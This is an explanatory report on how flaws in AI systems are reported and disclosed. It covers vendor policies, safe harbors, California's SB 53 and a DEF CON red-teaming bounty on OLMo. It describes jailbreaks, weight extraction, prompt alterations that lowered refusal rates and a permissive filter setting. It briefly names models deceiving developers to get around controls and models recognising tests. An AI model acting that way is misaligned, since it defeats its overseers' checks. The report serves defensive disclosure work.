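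The finished report is also a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organizations' software can interpret it. In an example from Longpre and colleagues, a researcher has extracted a layer of weights from an OpenAI model by sending it ordinary queries. The report file has separate entries for the flaw's high severity, the access an attacker would need, and the researcher's plan to disclose the flaw within 30 days. A recipient's software could use these entries to put urgent reports first.

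FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the report, and the reporter chooses among them. One is the CERT Coordination Center, through its online system VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that experts then review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notes for users. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Submitting a case*, people who use its own form get a tracking number by email, and the report stays "Pending" while staff decide whether to take the case.

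When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, much of its delivery system was still a demonstration. People could complete the form, download the report and get a list of suggested recipients, but the system could deliver reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues were still building the other connections, and there seems to be no later public account of how many now work.

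CISA, the US cybersecurity agency and one of the recipients, has since scheduled a new platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on September 17, 2026. It announced that after November 17 it would take vulnerability reports only through that platform. People can still use the older VINCE to reach CERT, but CISA won't act on reports sent there.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. These trials helped remove confusing terms but could not show what recipients would do. Each additional recipient of a report about an unfixed flaw also increases the risk of a leak. Longpre and colleagues avoid keeping a central store of reports, which would attract attackers.

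### What 264 vendors accept

A better reporting form doesn't help if the company won't accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. About 40% ran bug bounties, some by invitation only.

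Jailbreaks and hallucinations were rarely in scope, but the percentages that Piao and colleagues report for them have a much smaller denominator than 264. They counted the times a policy explicitly accepted or excluded each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to other customers' data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
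| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In their summary, Piao and colleagues give the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17%, but their counts show one acceptance among seven policies, or 14%, a figure they also use elsewhere in the paper. They may have divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions. With so few policies, one more acceptance would have doubled the count.

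Most of the 264 AI vendors have no stated position on jailbreak reports, and a vendor with a general security address might well read one, so the table's 73% should not be taken as the share that refuse them. Companies that provide models do better than the rest. About half mention AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% have no reporting channel. The student in the example would therefore have better prospects with a large model developer than with a typical vendor.

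Vendors' reasons for excluding flaws stem from the differences between AI and ordinary software. In five policies, vendors said that the behavior was hard to reproduce, and in two, that they couldn't patch it. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty for every jailbreak, since people could keep finding new ones indefinitely, but they are weaker reasons not to collect reports, because a developer that can't eliminate a flaw still needs to know how common and dangerous it is. Google and some other vendors accept such reports through separate channels.

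Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies mostly covered technical vulnerabilities. Some of this mismatch may arise because the incidents came from a public database to which journalists and users contribute, and they can notice a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than a stolen model. The survey ends in August 2025, and vendors were revising their policies often, so the share that mention AI is probably higher now.

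### Permission to look

People who test someone else's AI may break its terms of service or an anti-hacking law, even if they only intend to report what they find. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue researchers, take other legal action against them or restrict their accounts if they follow stated rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

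In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, pointed out that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice a thousand times to measure how often it is wrong may not be doing security research.

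HackerOne introduced a safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* lists three commitments by the company: to take no legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work.

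The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose the student tests a tutoring app whose owner has adopted the safe harbor but whose answers come from another company's model. The app's owner has promised not to sue, but the model's developer has not. The owner's support could still help the student if the developer complained.

HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers traditional security research, is on by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to its AI safe harbor. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't add systems to a company's program or oblige the company to pay for jailbreaks. HackerOne recommends that companies not decide alone whether research was in good faith and that they never withdraw protection retroactively. The second recommendation matters most to researchers, because they have to decide whether to run a test before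 they know whether the result will embarrass the company.

Companies have another reason to offer a safe harbor. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows the lab to publish without first warning a developer that offers no safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

### Official routes and developers' duties

Members of the public can report a vulnerability in any company's AI to CERT, or to CISA through VINCE-NT, though neither has to accept the case. In California, they can also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which runs a portal for the public and for frontier developers under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law defines frontier developers as those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

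The portal takes reports of critical safety incidents, a narrow category. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. Even if no one is hurt, an incident qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The student's jailbreak would not qualify, because it is only a flaw that might lead to harm.

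The law gives the public an option and developers a set of duties:

| | Members of the public | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | May report it | Must report it within 15 days of discovery |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No added duty | Must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use of models | No reporting route | Large developers must send summaries, normally every three months |
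| State's handling of the report | May review it | Must review it |

Under the statute, only developers submit the risk summaries. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is easy to misread because it invites "members of the public and frontier developers" to submit both the summaries and incident reports.

A member of the public who reports an incident may never learn what happened to the report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office has to publish yearly figures, but the text of the law on Counsel Stack limits them to anonymized, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. The office doesn't have to review reports from the public, so it could legally leave them out of the figures.

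Other official documents don't give the public a new way to report flaws. In July 2026, five agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan advised software makers to publish a disclosure policy with a safe harbor and to acknowledge reports within two or three business days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure advocates disclose.io. The advice doesn't change anti-hacking laws. From September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, not the public, to report vulnerabilities and incidents by set deadlines. Filing a report through FLARE-AI wouldn't by itself meet a developer's legal duties, because its designers built it to coordinate reports, not to format them for regulators.

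### Publishing early or waiting

Companies usually want time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it, because attackers could read about it and exploit it. Under Anthropic's terms, as CyberScoop quoted them in January 2026, researchers may not disclose a vulnerability to the public or a third party without notice from the company. Anthropic also says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Since rival developers are third parties, a researcher who follows these terms may have to wait before warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

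The argument for waiting to publish a flaw depends on someone fixing it in the meantime. That is a fair assumption for most software bugs but not for many AI flaws. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot flatters users who describe bad medical decisions, and nobody knows how to train this out of it. Keeping the finding private for two months would leave patients uninformed without producing a fix, and publishing it would hardly help an attacker.

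Transluce therefore treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently. If a serious security vulnerability, such as a universal jailbreak that works across many kinds of request, has a feasible fix, Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. They may agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a real effort. For behavioral flaws such as flattery or deception, Transluce decides case by case, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep people from choosing a safer product.

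Early publication can also pressure a company to fix a flaw sooner. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches for ordinary software. But under pressure, the company may quickly filter the published prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

Publishing only part of the finding avoids some of this. The student could report that a particular model's biology filter fails about 5% of the time against a certain type of prompt, but withhold the prompt. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some of its attack prompts, partly so it can later test whether a developer fixed the wider problem or only blocked the published examples. Withholding matters even more for open-weight models, which developers can't patch after release.

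A partial account makes the claim harder for readers to check, so it works best when a second party, such as CERT, has the full version. A researcher may also have given up this choice by contract. Transluce makes an exception to its 60-day limit for binding agreements, so the limit may not apply to the internal models it sees at OpenAI.

### More reports than people can read

AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write reports about them, but some of those reports are worthless. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports that overload security teams and obscure a valuable finding.

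Receiving slightly more reports than a team can check can cause long delays. If a team can check 20 reports a day and receives 25, its backlog grows by five a day. After 60 working days it has 300 unread reports, and a new one will wait 15 working days. That uses up three weeks of a 60-day limit on secrecy before anyone opens the report. If the team reads reports in the order they arrive, one that describes a dangerous flaw will wait as long as one that turns out to be mistaken.

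Valid reports are also multiplying, so removing the worthless ones wouldn't solve the problem. *Policy Pulse* reports that by July 2026 an Anthropic program called Glasswing had flagged 6,202 possible high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Of those that people had checked, 90.6% were real. If that rate held for the rest, maintainers would have about 5,600 vulnerabilities to fix even after dismissing the false alarms. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

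These were flaws that AI had found in ordinary software, but the same security teams and coordinators often handle flaws in AI too. A report about a model can also take longer to check. Software can easily run the student's prompt 59 times, but a person who knows biology may still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

Recipients can limit how many reports they accept from one sender, or ask for stronger evidence. Piao and colleagues found that two vendors addressed researchers' use of AI, including through a rule that they disclose it in their reports. Disclosure alone is a weak filter, since honest researchers may use AI to write up real flaws and careless ones may not admit to using it. Recipients can check the claim more directly by requiring the number of attempts and successes. A large laboratory could easily provide these figures, but the requirement might discourage an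 ordinary user who saw the flaw once, so it makes more sense to use the figures to rank reports than to require them before reading a report.

Senders can help by sending reports only as fast as recipients can handle them. In October 2026, OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds in software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. In November, OpenAI raised its top bounty to nearly $172,000, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Higher rewards should attract skilled researchers, but they also make it more worthwhile to submit hundreds of machine-written guesses.

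### Where to report a wrong evaluation

Suppose a reader wants OpenAI to resolve its two conflicting labels for the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA. The complaint isn't about the model's behavior, so there is no vulnerability for a bug bounty to reward and no incident for a database to record. CERT asks reporters to identify a vulnerable product, and California's portal asks them to describe a critical safety incident. All 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept reports of some combination of vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, and none lists errors in evaluation reports as a category. FLARE-AI has the same scope. The reader could enter the complaint in its description field, but would also have to make up a type of flaw and an impact.

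Transluce's policy comes closest to a channel for correcting evaluation reports. Its definition of behavioral flaws includes model behavior that undermines "the validity of evaluation results", such as recognizing a test. But the policy covers how Transluce discloses its own discoveries, not how readers can get someone else's report corrected.

Writing to the publisher is usually the best available way to report a flaw. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, often as part of the system card, and to include a way to contact the developer. The law doesn't require the developer to reply or correct anything. If the error comes from a benchmark, its maintainers need to know too. Asking about the problem publicly at least lets other readers see it while it remains unresolved. One public question led METR to clarify which version of GPT-5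 it had tested.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would cover most honest errors in this field, including a mislabeled expert score.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee who knows that the test records contradict a published claim about catastrophic risk could use that channel, but an outsider who suspects the same thing from the published figures has no equivalent.

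Reports of errors should be easier to handle than reports of flaws. The reader can quote the two passages, show the arithmetic and propose new wording, without running a prompt dozens of times. The reader also rarely needs to wait before publishing, because attackers gain nothing from learning that an expert score was mislabeled. An exception is an error that reveals a weak safeguard, as when a grader has marked a successful jailbreak as a failure. The finder should then send the developer two reports, a private one about the jailbreak for the security team and one about the false result for the people who can amend the document. The second report should leave out details that would help an attacker until the developer has had time to act.

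Companies could adapt their existing channels to take both kinds of report. A bounty on the open model OLMo has already invited outsiders to challenge the model's documentation as well as its behavior.

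## A field trial of outsiders correcting a model's documentation

The OLMo bounty took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs AI events there, organized it with the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that develops OLMo. In two days, 495 people tested the model and submitted 200 reports. The organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, as McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report in *To Err is AI* (2024). The organizers wanted to find flaws and also to develop a process for writing and sharing such reports, according to Goldman (2024), in *World’s biggest hacker fest spotlights AI’s soaring importance*.

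To earn a large bounty, a participant had to show a need to change OLMo's model card, a short document that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. Participants reported flaws in the model, but the immediate remedy was to correct the card. OLMo was weaker than GPT-4 even in 2024, so the particular attacks matter little now. The procedure is still a useful example of how a publisher might handle readers who dispute its figures.

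### The card and the rubric

Model cards at the time often listed benchmark scores but not the model's intended use. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argued in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that nobody could report a flaw against such a card. In the trial, a flaw was any unexpected behavior outside the model's "defined intent and scope", so no behavior could qualify if the card left out the intent.

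Ai2 and its partner in the trial, the Digital Safety Research Institute, therefore wrote a new card that combined scores with intended uses. They described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to screen out harmful requests and answers. According to the card, the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The two organizations deliberately kept the card short on detail and made some of its claims too ambitious, so that participants would have problems to find.

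AI Village's *Rubric* listed what the judges would grade. "Significance" meant whether the behavior violated the card. "Consistency" meant whether a published evaluation already covered the case. "Evidence" meant how the tester had chosen the prompts, what the tester had done to them and how many there were.

Testers who contradicted a published result had to meet a higher standard of proof than those who tested something new. This was reasonable, since the judges already had some evidence for the published result. But it discouraged participants from rechecking existing figures, and the organizers openly recommended the easier route of finding a topic the benchmarks had not covered.

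### The vendor's panel

Staff from Ai2 and its partner acted as a "vendor panel", judging the reports as a company would. Their basic rule, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, was to pay a bounty if a report led to a change in the documentation. Participants who disagreed with the panel could appeal to the organizers, who had promised that independent experts would settle disputes. Volunteers called ombuds took the participants' side in discussions and helped them improve their reports. McGregor and colleagues give no figures for appeals or reversed decisions.

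They also don't state how many of the 200 reports the panel accepted. The smallest bounty was $50, so $7,400 could have covered at most 148 reports. The number must be lower, because one participant earned $2,350 for nine reports and a $1,000 prize.

The panel changed its rules after half a day of judging. In ordinary security work, one successful attack is enough to prove a bug, and many participants were submitting single prompts that had produced a bad answer. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the panel raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for changing the card and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. It then judged every report again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

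The main delays came from the software and from judging by hand. The organizers had planned the event in three months and built its software by joining four existing components. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, an early arrival recalls trouble with registration, wifi and captchas. OLMo's responses were slow, and the borrowed laptops logged people out after an hour. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges working nonstop all weekend to read the reports. No one has published waiting times, but at least one report had no decision when the event closed, because its author had left out the statistics and had no time to add them.

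### Twelve unsafe answers in 100

Suppose a model card lists the share of unsafe answers as 5%. One unsafe answer doesn't contradict this, because someone who asks 100 questions will almost certainly get at least one even if the figure is right.

Now suppose that a tester asks 100 questions and gets 12 unsafe answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, then

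chance of 12 or more = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 100 ≈ 0.004

Each term is the chance of exactly k unsafe answers, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are unsafe. If the card were correct, a result this bad would occur in about 0.4% of tests, so it is strong evidence against the card. Nine unsafe answers would be much weaker evidence, since nine or more would occur about 6% of the time.

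The 0.4% applies to one tester who runs one test. If all 495 participants had each run such a test on an accurate card, about two would have found 12 or more unsafe answers by luck, and those two would have been the most likely to file reports. A panel can guard against this by repeating the test with new prompts of the same kind. The software at DEF CON also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts.

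The calculation fails completely if the tester's prompts differ from the ones behind the card's figure. Suppose that 90% of the developer's prompts were everyday questions, which got unsafe answers 2% of the time, and 10% were about drug doses, which got them 32% of the time. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

A tester who is worried about drug doses might make them a third of the prompts. The expected rate is then

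⅔ × 2% + ⅓ × 32% = 12%

The tester should expect 12 unsafe answers in 100 even though the card's figure is exactly right. The test result is still important because the rate of unsafe answers on a dangerous subject is 32%, much higher than the 5% average. The developer should add the 32% to the card and leave the 5% unchanged.

The tester and the developer must also count failures in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each harmful request, and the second had one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Likewise, if a tester checking the model card asks each question three times and counts any unsafe answer as a failure, a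 true rate of 5% per answer should produce about 14 failures per 100 questions, more than the 12 that seemed to refute the card.

The two sides also have to agree on what is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A tester who counts every answer to such questions as unsafe will report a higher rate of unsafe answers than a developer who doesn't.

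Repeating a few prompts many times adds less evidence than it seems to. Dustin Farley, the participant who earned $2,350, recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he ran 20 prompts 25 times each for one report. That makes 500 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation were 0.5, for example, the 500 answers would provide about as much evidence as 38 answers to separate prompts (500 / (1 + 24 × 0.5)). The panel asked him for more data and accepted the report after he added more prompts.

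### Two reports that changed the card

One of Farley's reports led to a new passage on the card. The passage stated that altering prompts in a certain way could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to 66–72%.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. He describes it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He asked OLMo to summarize laws that don't exist, and it invented their contents. He first submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each worked. The panel wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. Ai2 then added a warning that the model might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

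Both reports corrected omissions, and neither proved a stated rate wrong. Farley's left the 90% in place but added a condition under which it didn't hold, and Shea-Blymyer's added a use that the card had not addressed. Omissions were the kind of error that Litvak's AI reviewers found hardest. The participants had an advantage over those reviewers because they could query the model as well as read about it.

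### Lessons for process, documents and staff

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to a small peer review, and recommend starting with the checks that take the least effort. The panel did this and rejected most reports at the first stage, usually because they only gave another example of a known weakness. This saved work, but nobody has reported checking whether those rejections were right.

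They also recommend large rewards for systematic failures and small, limited ones for single examples. Their main evidence is Farley, who was frustrated at first, earned several $50 bounties and later won two of $500. One person's persistence is weak evidence for offering small bounties, though the large number of jailbreaks is better evidence for limiting them.

Another proposal is to filter reports by the sender's past record. Spot checks had found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. A filter would probably reduce these, but it might also exclude newcomers. The participant who struggled with the wifi, for example, had never submitted a bug report for a bounty before, and he earned a bounty after adding data to his first report.

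McGregor and colleagues' main lesson for model cards is to state what the model is for. They suggest that developers list both the uses they support and those they advise against. Ai2 had already disclaimed professional advice elsewhere, and its *Responsible use guidelines* contain such a warning, but the participants had only the card. Shea-Blymyer had therefore also exposed an inconsistency between two of Ai2's documents.

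A card should also describe the whole system. While judging the reports, the panel discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. This made jailbreaks easier and affected many of the reports, but participants couldn't see the setting. If a tester found a higher failure rate than the one on the card, the set-up at DEF CON might have been the cause.

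The report form also gave participants no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their grading in a block of text. McGregor and colleagues consider such labels the most powerful improvement the organizers could make. With them, a judge could check a sample of a participant's decisions and recalculate the failure rate.

McGregor and colleagues recommend having experts available for every use a model supports. The panel consulted legal specialists and looked up whether certain chemicals were dangerous. It had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, and on the second day it accepted reports only in English. They suspect that the panel managed partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds, and that a wider public would send more varied reports.

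McGregor and colleagues advise developers to prohibit any use for which they can't judge reports. This is prudent, but it also lets a developer dispose of complaints by adding a disclaimer, which is much easier than fixing a model. They argue that the new warning about legal advice makes harm to responsible users much less likely, but they don't provide evidence that users read model cards.

The panel also needed people to explain its decisions. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without in-person conversations. Farley understood the new requirements better after a chance encounter with a judge on the first evening. An online program would need a deliberate substitute for such conversations, such as published examples of accepted reports.

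### A willing developer and a room of hackers

The trial shows that outsiders can get a document changed within two days when its publisher has agreed to consider their evidence. It can't establish how many errors they would find in an ordinary model card, because the trial's card had deliberate gaps and exaggerations. The organizers also couldn't measure what participants missed because, unlike the BMJ's researchers, they had no fixed list of planted errors.

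The results depended heavily on who took part. Most reports concerned the content filter, as one might expect at a hacking conference. Doctors or teachers might have ignored the filter and found bad advice in their own fields. Payment also influenced what people submitted, as the rush for $50 bounties showed, so the trial doesn't show what unpaid readers would report.

The trial's most serious limitation is that the panel was not independent. The developer and its partner wrote the card, judged the complaints and decided on the corrections, and their staff are nine of the paper's thirteen authors. Ai2 invited the criticism and publishes its models openly, so it had little reason to suppress a finding. A company whose sales depended on a 95% refusal rate would have a stronger reason to call the evidence inadequate. AI Village promised to publish all the reports, appeals and model outputs,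 which would let outsiders re-judge a sample of the rejected reports without knowing the panel's decisions. If the outsiders accepted many of them, the panel was too strict or biased.

### After the trial

Some of these lessons carried over to later systems. FLARE-AI, three of whose authors also worked on the OLMo paper, sorts reports early and has a field for failure rates. Specific warnings about uses have not lasted as well. The card for a later Ai2 model, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, has a risks section with only a short, general warning that the models have limited safety training and can produce problematic outputs.

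The organizers had assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's card were accurate, but they found during the trial that faulty evaluations could give false assurance about a model. They also found that developers had trouble using the participants' findings at scale. For the 2025 conference, they announced AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, with bounties for showing that an evaluation was incomplete or contained errors, even if the model had behaved as its card described.
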